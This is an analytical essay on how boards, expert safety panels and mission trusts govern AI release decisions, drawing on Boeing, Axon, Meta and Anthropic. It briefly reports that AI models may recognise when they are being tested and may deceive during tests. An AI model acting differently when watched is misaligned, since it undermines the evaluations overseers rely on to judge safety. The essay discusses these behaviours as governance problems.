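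Boeing's directors did not hear engineers' concerns, which went to an internal review body with no reporting line to the board. None of the board's five standing committees was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee, which handled risk, concentrated on money and production, and never mentioned "safety" in connection with the 737 MAX between the plane's development and its grounding.

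The first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018, killed 189 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, estimated that without a fix the fleet would suffer a fatal crash every two or three years, and Boeing reached the same conclusion. But the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, assured directors that the aircraft was safe. The directors held their first call about the crash more than three weeks after it happened, and attendance was optional. At a two-day meeting in December they set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters, and in February they decided to delay any investigation. In March 2019 a second crash killed 157 people, and the FAA grounded the aircraft three days later.

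Zurn ruled that the shareholders had a case on both parts of the test, that the board had no system for monitoring safety and that it had ignored the warning of the first crash. Some of the evidence that directors knew they should have done more came from Arthur Collins, a member of the board. After the second crash he reminded a colleague that every board meeting at Medtronic, a medical device maker where both had been directors, had begun with product quality and safety.

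### What Boeing changed, and what happened in January 2024

Boeing's board moved quickly once it started. In April 2019 it spent more than two hours on the 737 MAX and set up a temporary committee, which recommended a permanent one. The board created the Aerospace Safety Committee that August to oversee safety from design and manufacture to maintenance. By late October safety reports were reaching executives and directors, and employees had a way to get complaints to the board. Muilenburg later accepted that better information would have supported grounding the fleet soon after the first crash. The board had always had the power to create such a committee and reporting line, which might have saved the 157 people killed in the second crash.

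In December 2019 Boeing's board dismissed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, seven weeks after its chair, David Calhoun, said that Muilenburg had "done everything right". Calhoun, a director since 2009, replaced him.

Boeing's directors settled with shareholders over the 737 Max crashes in 2021 for $237.5 million. Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* (2021) put the cost of the crashes to Boeing at more than $20 billion, so the settlement recovered less than 1.2 per cent of it. The directors' insurers paid, and up to $29.7 million went to the shareholders' lawyers. Carrier Management (2021) reported that the directors admitted no wrongdoing. Boeing also agreed to separate the posts of chair and chief executive, publish annual safety reports and create an ombudsperson for employees who do certification work for the FAA. FOX 13 Seattle's *Judge approves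 $237.5M Boeing settlement with investors over 737 Max* reported that the terms also required a new director with aviation or safety experience. A judge approved the deal on 24 February 2022 (Manufacturing Business Technology, *Judge OKs Boeing Settlement with Investors Over 737 Max*, 2022). Lieff Cabraser, a law firm that acted for the shareholders, called it the largest cash settlement of an oversight case in Delaware.

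On 5 January 2024, minutes after Alaska Airlines flight 1282 left Portland, Oregon, a panel blew out of the side of the aircraft, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 9. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, found that Boeing's factory had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place, and blamed the company's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. The following month an expert panel that the FAA had convened reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of its staff on safety culture. In March Boeing's chief executive, Dave Calhoun, announced that he would step down by the end of the year.

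Boeing's Aerospace Safety Committee had existed for more than four years by then, and its responsibilities included manufacturing. It may have prevented other accidents that nobody will hear about. It may also be that no committee meeting several times a year can detect missing bolts, although this one could have asked whether workers had the training to fit them. Either way, the committee did not make Boeing's production safe. If an AI developer's board has a safety committee, outsiders can infer that the company has met a minimum standard, but little more.

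### How much AI developers leave to the chief executive

Most developers have not promised even that much in public. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (2025) compared the safety frameworks of twelve developers with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on 65 criteria, from 0 per cent for no mention to 100 per cent for an exemplary commitment. Anthropic had the highest weighted average, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

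Only three of the twelve companies scored above 10 per cent for board-level oversight of risk: OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver, with 90 per cent each, and Anthropic, with 25 per cent. Counting Anthropic is generous, since its directors received safety reports and approved changes to its policy but had no designated risk committee. OpenAI's framework allowed its board to reverse managers' decisions, and Naver's gave the final decision to the board or its risk committee. At the other companies, executives generally made the final decision.

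Ten of the twelve frameworks explained reasonably well how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model. They were much weaker on who could stop the executives from making a bad decision. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and most had no senior risk officer. A company that copied the best commitment on each governance criterion would score 75 per cent, against a median of 20 per cent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this gap may be a failure to adopt methods that banks and airlines already use, whereas measuring the risks of AI may require methods that do not exist yet.

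The scores cover published promises, so a company with strong but unpublished procedures scores badly, and one that breaks impressive promises scores well. SaferAI had also helped one of the twelve companies, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, to write its framework. Some of the findings are out of date because the study used Anthropic's policy of May 2025. Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide on most models.

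The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) also listed independent oversight among the basic requirements that companies were failing to meet in December 2025. None of the nine companies in the institute's summer 2026 edition earned better than a C+, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), though those grades also reflect factors such as documented harms and technical assessments.

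### Part-time directors with second-hand information

Directors usually have other jobs, which can limit the time they give to safety questions. Narasimhan, an Anthropic director, also runs one of the world's largest drug companies, while Anthropic releases new models every few months. Boeing had a temporary safety committee after two crashes killed 346 people, but more than half of the committee's eighteen fact-finding sessions had only one director present.

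Defenders of boards reply that directors don't have to examine every model. They can set the thresholds, choose the testers and take over only when the testers disagree or the danger is unusually high. Saviano (2024), in *Politicians and nonprofits will struggle to keep AI in check*, recommends giving a seat to an AI expert and setting up an ethics council to advise the board, though research on banks leaves it uncertain how much expert directors help. Delegation saves time on routine releases but little on disputed ones, where directors would have to understand the evidence well enough to overrule somebody.

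A second objection is that a board mostly knows what management tells it. Muilenburg told Boeing's directors that press reports of withheld information were "categorically false", and they did not press him. The remedy is a reporting channel that bypasses the chief executive. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic allowed staff to report breaches anonymously and promised a way to bring complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to directors. G42 promised annual external audits. With such a channel in 2018, Boeing's directors could have learned what the company's engineers already knew.

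Another problem is that sometimes nobody at an AI developer knows whether a model is safe. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that its models may recognise when they are being tested, which it calls "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to the Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. A board could therefore approve a dangerous model even if the company's scientists and chief executive reported honestly. Expert panels and trustees would face the same difficulty. A board can, however, decide in advance that missing evidence counts against release.

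### Whose interests the directors serve

The most serious objection to ordinary boards is that directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. Zurn acknowledged that the primary victims of the crashes were the dead and their families, but the case concerned the harm to Boeing, which received the settlement money. In the previous section's invented example, better reporting to the board would only confirm the calculation that favoured release. A public benefit corporation's directors may choose to delay a release, but the law hardly requires them to.

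Saviano argues that boards should go well beyond their legal duty, because governments and nonprofits are unlikely to restrain AI companies. This relies on the goodwill of directors whose companies are racing one another. Bainbridge's answer is sounder. If the law forbids a dangerous release, directors cannot knowingly approve it, however profitable it would be. The government then decides about the gravest risks and leaves the rest to the board. That division works only if such laws exist and the penalties are large enough to deter companies. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Anthropic had sales of $16 billion in the first half of 2026, according to a headline in NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, so the maximum fine for one violation would equal about sixteen minutes of its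 sales.

### Deciding in advance how to pause

A board that waits for a crisis to find out whether it can stop a release will have to argue with people whose bonuses depend on the launch. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026), Rohan Sharma, who works on international AI standards, proposes that boards across the industry decide beforehand who has the authority to pause a release, how the company will pay for the delay, and what happens to anyone who ignores the pause.

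The board would write down who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what has to change before work resumes and who can override it. Anyone who overrode a pause would have to record the reasons before the release, so a chief executive could still prevail but could not release the model first and explain later. Anthropic's policy does part of this by naming the people who decide and the special cases that need the approval of the board and trustees. The chief executive himself announced the company's pause of general releases in November 2026, so it doesn't show whether the board could impose a pause against his wishes.

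Boards can easily overlook how financial commitments limit their power to pause a launch. Sharma suggests that before approving a launch, directors ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay, including continuing computing bills, promises to customers, and the effect on cash and executives' pay. If the delay would cause a financial crisis, the board has no practical power to pause. Developers sign contracts for computing capacity long before they know whether the model they will run is safe. The same NDTV Profit headline puts Anthropic's cloud liabilities at $750 billion, so its directors may have made some of their most important safety decisions when they approved those contracts. Boeing's board had set a target of 57 aircraft a month, and after the first crash Muilenburg was concerned that the FAA's emergency order might restrict "near-term deliveries".

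Sharma wants any bypass of a pause to be escalated promptly to a board committee, with a plan to correct the problem and clear consequences for whoever did it. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes the company's Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, and the company uses a separate document to comply with SB 53, so a breach of the policy alone might not bring a fine. A board can still penalize executives through their contracts, for example by cancelling unvested shares. But Boeing's directors called Muilenburg's dismissal a retirement, which let him keep share awards worth about $38.6 million. The shareholders sued over that decision too, and Zurn dismissed the claim.

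## The case for expert safety panels

Boeing's directors learned about the 737 MAX mainly from the chief executive they were supposed to oversee. An expert safety panel would fix this because its members could read the engineers' results themselves and notice what a manager's summary leaves out.

Interpreting AI test results takes specialist knowledge. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) rates a model as a medium risk if it gives a specialist with a doctorate some help in developing a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. The rating rises to high if the model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone with only a general scientific education, and Microsoft must then add safeguards before release. Telling the two levels apart requires knowing which steps in making a weapon beginners usually fail at, and whether the model helped with those or only with steps that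 textbooks explain. A director who runs a drug company might be able to judge this for biology but would struggle to do so for cyberattacks.

The results also go out of date. Microsoft screens its most advanced models during and after initial training, after further training and before release, and then at least every six months. Directors who meet a few times a year cannot follow all this screening for several models at once.

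A panel also has fewer interests to balance. An ordinary board weighs safety against revenue and competition, which its defenders consider a strength, but it can give up some safety for an earlier launch without anyone recording the trade-off. If a panel first states in writing how dangerous the model is, the directors have to accept the finding or openly disagree. The company can pay panel members a fixed fee, with no shares or launch bonus. Stelling and colleagues note that independent checks in other high-risk industries help stop commercial pressure from overriding safety. Hospitals and drug regulators already use expert panels.

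### Five choices in designing a panel

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) divides the design of a panel into five choices: its responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision rules and resources. The paper uses the term "ethics board" but focuses on reducing serious harm, so most of its analysis applies to safety panels.

A panel's responsibilities determine when it can step in. It might advise the directors, review releases and research publications, help to assess risks, examine the company's risk management, interpret its ethical principles or receive reports from whistleblowers. Reviewing releases lets the panel step in at the decisive moment. Advising directors helps only if the directors are able and willing to act. Examining risk management is most useful where a company has no internal auditors. Extra risk assessment can do harm, because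 other teams may check less carefully if they expect the panel to catch their mistakes.

Choosing a panel's legal structure means trading information against independence. Employees on an internal panel know whom to ask and how the company works, but managers can disband the panel and damage its members' careers. An external panel, which is a separate legal body with a contract, can speak more freely and could serve several companies. However, it learns only what the company chooses to share, and few companies want to give an outsider much power.

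Schuett and colleagues found that most panels had between 10 and 20 members, and that none of the external panels seemed to require full-time work. Part-time members are easier to recruit, since the few qualified people usually have other jobs, but they may not understand the company well enough to challenge it. The first appointments matter most, because a bad choice can destroy the panel. After that, Schuett and colleagues would let members choose their own successors and allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as misconduct, never because of how a member voted.

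A panel's voting rules can determine whether a model is released. Suppose a ten-member panel needs a two-thirds majority of all its members, which means seven votes, to stop a release. If three members are ill or abstain, the other seven must all agree, or the model goes out. If the company instead needs seven votes in favour before it can release anything, any one of those seven can block the release. It also matters who can call a meeting, because a panel that meets only when the company invites it cannot respond to an emergency that the company would rather ignore.

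Whether a panel's decisions bind the company depends on the legal structure. A contract with an external panel can make them binding, but if the company breaks the contract, the most it faces is a claim for compensation, which a rich developer could treat as the price of an early release. The contract could also let the board of directors override the panel by the same majority that the panel needed to reach its decision. Rights that come from the charter or a special share class are harder to escape.

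The last choice, resources, covers money, information and outside help. A company that pays a panel year by year can use the next payment as leverage, so Schuett and colleagues prefer a trust that the company funds several years ahead. Information is harder to secure. Managers can withhold results, delay them or bury them in long documents, and whistleblowers may exaggerate problems. A panel therefore needs several sources, including internal auditors and a few employees it trusts.

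Schuett and colleagues see expert safety panels only as an extra layer of defence. They think the panels mostly support or duplicate work that other parts of a company could do, and that a panel's value depends largely on who its members are.

### Internal and advisory panels at Google and Microsoft

Google created an expert panel in 2019 and dissolved it over objections to its first members. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) announced the council on 26 March. According to Time, Google asked the eight members for advice on questions such as facial recognition and biased algorithms, but did not have to follow it. HealthExec reported that the council was due to meet four times that year, and that staff and outside critics objected to two members. Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, had made disputed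 comments about transgender people. Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company, and her appointment reopened an argument about military uses of Google's AI. Some 2,300 employees signed a petition. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had given any advice.

Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, has since relied on committees of its own staff. Its Responsibility and Safety Council recommends whether to continue developing or deploying a model, and on what conditions. Its AGI Safety Council concentrates on extreme risks from future systems that match people on most mental tasks. Both councils are internal, so they depend on the managers they advise.

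Microsoft's internal committee has a longer record. Eric Horvitz, then director of the company's research division, and Brad Smith, its president, founded Aether (short for "AI and ethics in engineering and research") in 2016 and drew its members from across the company. In 2017 an Aether working group proposed criteria for "sensitive" uses of AI, such as a significant chance of serious injury or of restricting someone's human rights. Products that met the criteria went to a review committee before deployment. According to *Aether Committee*, a page on Horvitz's website, these reviews led Microsoft to turn down some customers' projects and limit others. In 2018 Horvitz claimed that the committee "has teeth" and had stopped significant sales, GeekWire reported, but he gave no details. Researchers at Berkeley found that Aether also helped to write the company's policy on defence contracts,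 according to VentureBeat. Most of this evidence comes from Horvitz, who chaired the committee. Any disagreements with senior leaders stayed inside the company, so outsiders can't tell how often those leaders overruled it.

In 2019 Microsoft moved the reviews to a permanent department, the Office of Responsible AI, and left Aether with what Microsoft calls an advisory role to senior leaders. Aether's experts still examined an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 months before its general release. But under Microsoft's 2026 framework, executive officers or their delegates make the final decision on release after receiving a recommendation. The framework commits the company to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. The web summary of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* for 2026 describes a central review before release and does not mention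 Aether.

This history can be read as a success, since a committee's procedure became part of the company's routine. But companies can still easily remove the people who work on ethics inside them. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft had laid off its central AI ethics and society team, which had helped product teams apply the company's principles. Microsoft responded that product teams now had their own people to do this work.

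Microsoft and OpenAI also set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models before release, and Microsoft reports that the board reviewed GPT-4. Microsoft nevertheless tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice, according to Madhyamam's summary of a *New Yorker* investigation. A Microsoft spokesman at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but the company confirmed it after the investigation appeared.

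### Axon's ethics board

Axon, the maker of Taser stun weapons, publicly broke its promise to consult its AI ethics board. Axon's directors had appointed the board's first members and paid each of them $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting attended. The board met officially twice a year and could not bind the company, but it had some influence. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) credits it with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and with the withdrawal of a tool for collecting data from social media.

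In May 2022 Axon's ethics board voted 8–4 against a small trial of Taser-carrying drones, which police would have used only where they might otherwise have fired a gun. Knowing that Axon could go ahead anyway, the members also worked out safeguards for the trial. On 2 June, soon after a gunman killed children at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan to station the drones in schools and other public places, surrounded by cameras streaming live video. The board had never evaluated that plan. Its chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup (2023) that he had begged Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, not to announce it without consulting the board.

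Nine of the twelve members resigned on 6 June, and Axon halted the plan. Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* quotes Smith calling it "unfortunate" that they had left before the company could address their technical questions. The members later published their reasons. The Policing Project's *ION Takeaways* noted that Axon was still promoting armed drones at its own conference, and the company later bought a maker of military drones.

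The resignations achieved in days what the 8–4 vote had not, but members can resign only once, and Axon lost the people most likely to object to its next plan. The original board ended with the resignations, and in late 2022 Axon announced a new council, with 11 members in the United States and 7 in Britain, to give feedback on a limited number of products.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has given outsiders binding power over posts on its social networks, though not over AI models. The bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025) define its purpose as protecting freedom of expression by making independent decisions on important pieces of content and advising Meta on its content policies. Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can bring cases to the board, and so can Meta.

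Meta had a large part in choosing the first members of the Oversight Board. Under the board's charter (2023), Meta selected the co-chairs and then chose the other candidates jointly with them. Meta also appointed the trustees who formally confirmed the candidates. A committee of the board has selected candidates since. Meta says it cannot dismiss members and must carry out their rulings unless doing so would break the law.

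The board's wider recommendations do not bind Meta, which only has to answer them within 60 days. Meta has nevertheless implemented about 75 per cent of them, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* counts 326 that it had answered by the end of 2025. The percentage gives a clearer notice to users the same weight as a change of policy, however. When Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025, the board could respond only with sharp public criticism. In September 2026 it ruled that Meta should have removed a fake video of a Scottish politician, and called the company's rules on AI-generated content inadequate. Meta had not agreed to many of the board's earlier recommendations on labelling such content, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*.

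The board was still active in October 2026, when it criticised Meta for removing the accounts of "No Kings" activists, who oppose some of President Trump's policies, just before nationwide protests (The National, *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*, 2026). Meta blamed an automated error.

Funding is the weaker part of the arrangement. Meta pays into a trust from which it cannot withdraw money, which protects the board until the trust runs out. Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*, reports that the board has received more than $280 million and issued over 200 binding rulings. That is about $1.4 million per ruling, though the money also paid for the board's recommendations. In 2024 Meta promised at least $30 million a year for three years. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending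 funding to the Oversight Board* reported that the company had cut its payments, was referring fewer cases and might stop paying after 2028. In May, Paolo Carozza, a co-chair, announced that new money would cover the board's operations through 2028 (*Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*). The amount was $13 million, according to MediaPost. The board would also like to advise AI companies, but that requires changes to its legal documents, and Meta has not acted on them.

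Meta's compliance with its Oversight Board's rulings on posts is limited evidence that an AI developer would obey a panel with power over its releases. Restoring or deleting one post costs Meta next to nothing, while delaying a model could cost a developer billions. Meta also kept larger decisions, such as those on fact-checking, for itself.

### What each kind of power costs when the panel is wrong

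A duty to consult gives a safety panel more power than a right to advise but less than a veto. The company must present its plan and hear the panel's answer before acting, but it may go ahead even if the panel objects. OpenAI uses the other two arrangements. Its Safety Advisory Group receives a scorecard of risks and advises leaders, according to the Sun Journal, while the Safety and Security Committee of its nonprofit parent can stop a release.

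| The panel's power | If it objects to a safe model | If it clears a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| To advise | Executives can ignore it, at little cost beyond embarrassment if the objection leaks | Executives can cite the advice, and other teams may check less carefully |
| To be consulted | The release waits for the consultation, and executives have to answer the objection | The same false comfort, with more authority because the consultation was compulsory |
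| To stop a release | The company loses revenue and customers lose a useful product until the panel relents or someone overrides it | Executives and directors can still refuse, but may assume that the panel has done the checking |

A duty to consult a panel has little force if a company can skip it without consequences. Axon had such a duty and Microsoft was supposed to get clearance for its tests, but both went ahead without doing so. A developer could guard against this technically, for example by setting up its release system so that nobody can launch a model until the panel's opinion is on file.

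A veto reduces one kind of mistake and adds to another. Take 100 invented models, of which two would cause a disaster if released. Executives wrongly approve 30 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly hold back 5 per cent of safe ones. The panel is better at spotting danger but more cautious, so it wrongly clears 20 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly objects to 10 per cent of safe ones. A model goes out only if both approve it. If their mistakes are independent of each other, the chances are:

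Dangerous model released: 30% × 20% = 6%

Safe model held back: 1 − (95% × 90%) = 14.5%

Without the panel, the company would expect to release 0.6 dangerous models and hold back 4.9 safe ones. With the panel's veto, it would expect to release 0.12 dangerous models and hold back 14.2 safe ones. The company therefore holds back about 19 more safe models for each disaster it avoids. If each delay costs $20 billion, as in the earlier example, the veto is worth having when a disaster would do more than about $390 billion of damage. By that standard, a veto makes sense for models that might start an epidemic but not for those that might give a customer bad tax advice.

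This result depends heavily on the panel's mistakes being independent of the executives' mistakes. If the panel sees only what the executives see, it may miss the same dangerous models, and the share that gets past both could rise from 6 per cent to as high as 20 per cent. A much weaker panel that missed half of the dangerous models but had its own sources would do better, because only 15 per cent would get past both. Paying for separate tests may therefore do more for safety than recruiting more eminent members.

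### Appointment, survival and the small circle of experts

Critics object that companies appoint the panels that are supposed to check them. Google, Microsoft and Axon all chose their own panels, and Meta chose the members who then chose the rest of its panel. Even a company that doesn't pick flatterers can avoid anyone likely to resign publicly in protest. Schuett and colleagues favour letting a panel appoint its own successors, which weakens the company's influence with each new member. But nobody outside can dismiss such a panel, which is what Fried and Reiter dislike about mission guardians. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful panel would need oversight, and suggest a central body to oversee the panels of many companies.

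A panel that annoys its company may not last. Google ended its council after nine days, and Meta can let its board's money run out. Advance funding keeps a panel going for a while, but a panel that worked for several developers would be better protected, because no single developer could close it by leaving. The Oversight Board's difficulty in signing up AI companies as clients shows that such a panel would need the freedom to accept other clients from the start. Losing a panel can also hurt the company, at least when the members have a public reputation and are willing to explain why they left. Axon kept its drone plan after its panel voted against it, but dropped the plan within days of the members' resignations.

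The shortage of independent experts is harder to fix. Few people understand the most advanced models, and many of them work for the developers or used to. Miles Brundage, one of the nine who left Axon's AI ethics board, was working at OpenAI at the time. People from the same few companies may share assumptions about which dangers are serious, and they may hope to be hired by a company they are reviewing. A panel can recruit specialists in epidemics, computer security or industrial accidents, who can judge the harm without knowing how to train a model. It can also bring in an outside expert for one decision and, under some rules, give that person a vote. Neither step helps much with dangers that come from the models themselves, such as deception during tests, because most of the people who study those dangers belong to the same small group.

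### Questions that expertise does not settle

Even a perfectly independent panel would have no special right to decide how much danger other people should accept. Axon's ethics board faced this problem when it voted on Taser-equipped drones. It commissioned a review of research on whether Tasers lead police to use force more or less often, and the evidence was mixed. Members took seriously the possibility that the drones would save lives by replacing guns. Still, eight of the twelve voted no, largely because some police agencies fail to enforce their own policies or punish misconduct, and they thought it irresponsible to give those agencies a new weapon. All twelve had the same evidence, so the split probably had as much to do with how much they trusted the police and which harms they thought worse as with the research.

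One reply is that the panel could rule only on facts, certifying whether a model has crossed a threshold that someone else has set. But that works only if the threshold is clear, and every developer that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". A panel that has to decide what "acceptable" means is making a value judgement.

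Axon's board took a better approach by proposing, among other safeguards, that police agencies should always get authorisation from their legislature before using the drones. The experts judged the weapon and the conditions for using it, and left elected politicians to decide whether their community wanted it. An AI panel with a veto could do the same by refusing to clear a model above a certain level of danger until a government had agreed to the risk. The company's executives would probably complain that the panel was delaying their product for a decision that no government had offered to make.

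## The case for trustees who choose the directors

An expert panel can find that a model is dangerous, but somebody else usually decides whether to release it, and Axon announced its school drones without asking its panel. Another approach is to leave the decision with the board of directors and have mission trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, elect a majority of the board. The directors keep their ordinary legal powers, but investors can't vote out that majority over an expensive delay.

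Anthropic set out the argument in 2023, when it announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Customers, employees and suppliers deal with a company directly, so they can bargain over how it affects them. The general public has no contract with the company and cannot demand compensation for the danger it creates. Company law does little to correct this, because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and companies often pay directors in shares. Anthropic concluded that ordinary boards serve outsiders worse as a company's effects on them (its externalities) grow. It thought that AI's externalities might be larger than those of any earlier technology, and that the kinds of laws that restrain other dangerous industries had yet to catch up with AI.

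In the earlier invented example, an early release earned shareholders $15 billion on average and left society $35 billion worse off, so shareholders would have reason to replace directors who chose to wait. Although the public would still have no vote, trustees without shares would gain nothing from the early release and could replace directors who chose it.

But directors face pressures other than elections. Directors whom trustees elect still owe duties that only shareholders can enforce in court. The 2023 plan also insulated the trustees from any financial interest in Anthropic, but did not extend this protection to the directors they choose. A director with a large shareholding might hesitate to delay a model, even if trustees elected them.

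### The plan of 2023

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the trust, explains how it was meant to work. Trustees usually look after property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which exists to achieve an aim and has no such beneficiaries. It shares the company's aim of combining the pursuit of profit with developing AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The trustees must therefore consider profit as well as safety, as the directors of a public benefit corporation must.

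Anthropic gave the trust a special share class, Class T, with almost no financial value and the right to elect some of the directors. The trustees would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Investors from the 2023 funding round onwards got their own seat. Anthropic phased in the trust's power because it thought that a young company works best with few people to consult, and that checks matter more as its effects on society grow.

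The trustees could also request any information their purpose reasonably required, and the company had to notify them of certain actions that would significantly change it or its business. The company could refuse a request to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit. These rights did not let the trustees block any action. Anthropic did not expect them to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions, and saw their job as making sure that its leaders had reason to check future models for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market.

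A large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority grew over time. Morley and colleagues presented this as a failsafe for an untried design. Zach Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that because shareholders could apparently overrule the trust and the details were unclear, Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could do anything shareholders disliked.

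The trustees also gained their majority later than expected. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, drawing on the company's incorporation documents, reported that the trust would be able to elect three of the five directors from November 2024. Anthropic did not announce a trust-appointed majority until April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan joined the board. The majority lasted just over five weeks, until Jay Kreps, head of the data company Confluent and the first director the trustees had elected, stepped down on 22 May.

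Ewan Kingston, who teaches business ethics, calculated that this left three trust-appointed directors on a board of six. He had to guess some of the names, and thought Anthropic was probably counting Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, as one of the trust's directors. In late September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that one of the seven seats was still vacant.

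### Anthropic's share classes after the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The trust now holds one Class T share, which elects four of the seven directors. The seven founders jointly control one Class F share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), public investors, who buy Class A shares, cannot outvote the trust or the founders.

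The founders own far less of the company than they control. Financial Express lists their holdings, which add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some options. At the listing price of $83, those shares were worth about $141 billion, compared with $1.1 trillion for all the shares then outstanding:

$141 billion ÷ $1,100 billion ≈ 13%

This is close to Mark Zuckerberg's position at Meta, except that seven people share the power and it doesn't extend to the trust's directors. Each founder still at the company has one vote on how to use the Class F share.

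Public shareholders can vote on general matters, but they can't win if the founders vote against them. The L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) concludes that shareholders could do nothing if management proved not up to the job. They can still sell their shares. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that the share price will react when a safety decision costs money, and that investors will then have reason to press the company.

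| | Plan in 2023 | After the listing in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Directors the trust elects | One of five, rising to three of five | Four of seven, one of them only with a board committee's consent |
| Who decides the other seats | Shareholders, with one seat for investors from the 2023 round onwards | The founders, through their 50.1% of the votes |
| Who can remove the trust's powers without the trustees | A supermajority of shareholders, growing over time | All seven founders together with a majority of voting shareholders |
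| Which investors can enforce the trust's terms | Groups with a large enough stake for long enough | Holders of 10% of the relevant votes for at least a year |

The new structure protects the company well against wealthy outsiders. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers thought Twitter was worth that refusing would have breached the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Anthropic's directors could refuse such an offer, because a public benefit corporation may weigh other interests. A bidder who bought every Class A share would still have fewer votes than the founders and no say over the trust's four seats.

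In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the structure as having no direct precedent among public companies and warns investors that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* (2026).

The founders' control will last until about three years after fewer than three of them remain at the company. Shareholders will then elect the other three directors without a dominant founder vote. They will not be able to replace all three at once, because directors will then come up for election in different years, according to KSL.com's *Who controls powerful AI? Anthropic has a plan for long after its leaders depart* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the blogger thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point.

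### How a model gets released

Before each release, Anthropic's own staff on the Frontier Red Team test whether the model could help cyberattackers, Sharma explains. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide under the Responsible Scaling Policy whether to release the model, and may delay it, restrict who can use it or keep it from general use. The board's safety and risk committee helps oversee this work.

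The process can restrain a release, as it did with Claude Mythos. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and limited it to selected partners. On 9 June the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with safeguards that restricted certain cyber, biological and chemical capabilities. The original Mythos stayed restricted.

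The trustees have a formal role in one kind of case. Suppose Anthropic's safeguards could not remove the danger that a new model would help someone make a biological weapon, but a rival's model already offered most of the same help. Anthropic's executives might argue that releasing the new model would add little danger. If a risk report relies heavily on this argument, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve it. The rule makes sense because a developer could otherwise use the argument to excuse almost any release, as long as its rivals were equally careless.

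If the trustees refused approval, the executives could hold the model back, strengthen its safeguards, or rewrite the report to rely mainly on the company's own safeguards, so that it no longer needed the trustees' approval. The people who want the release may therefore have some influence over whether the trustees get a say. Sharma asks who ensures that the company gets the required approvals before going ahead, and how it would settle a disagreement between management, the board and the trust. The trustees' right to approve a risk report is also less secure than their right to elect directors, which is in the charter, because it comes from a voluntary policy that the company can change with the board's approval.

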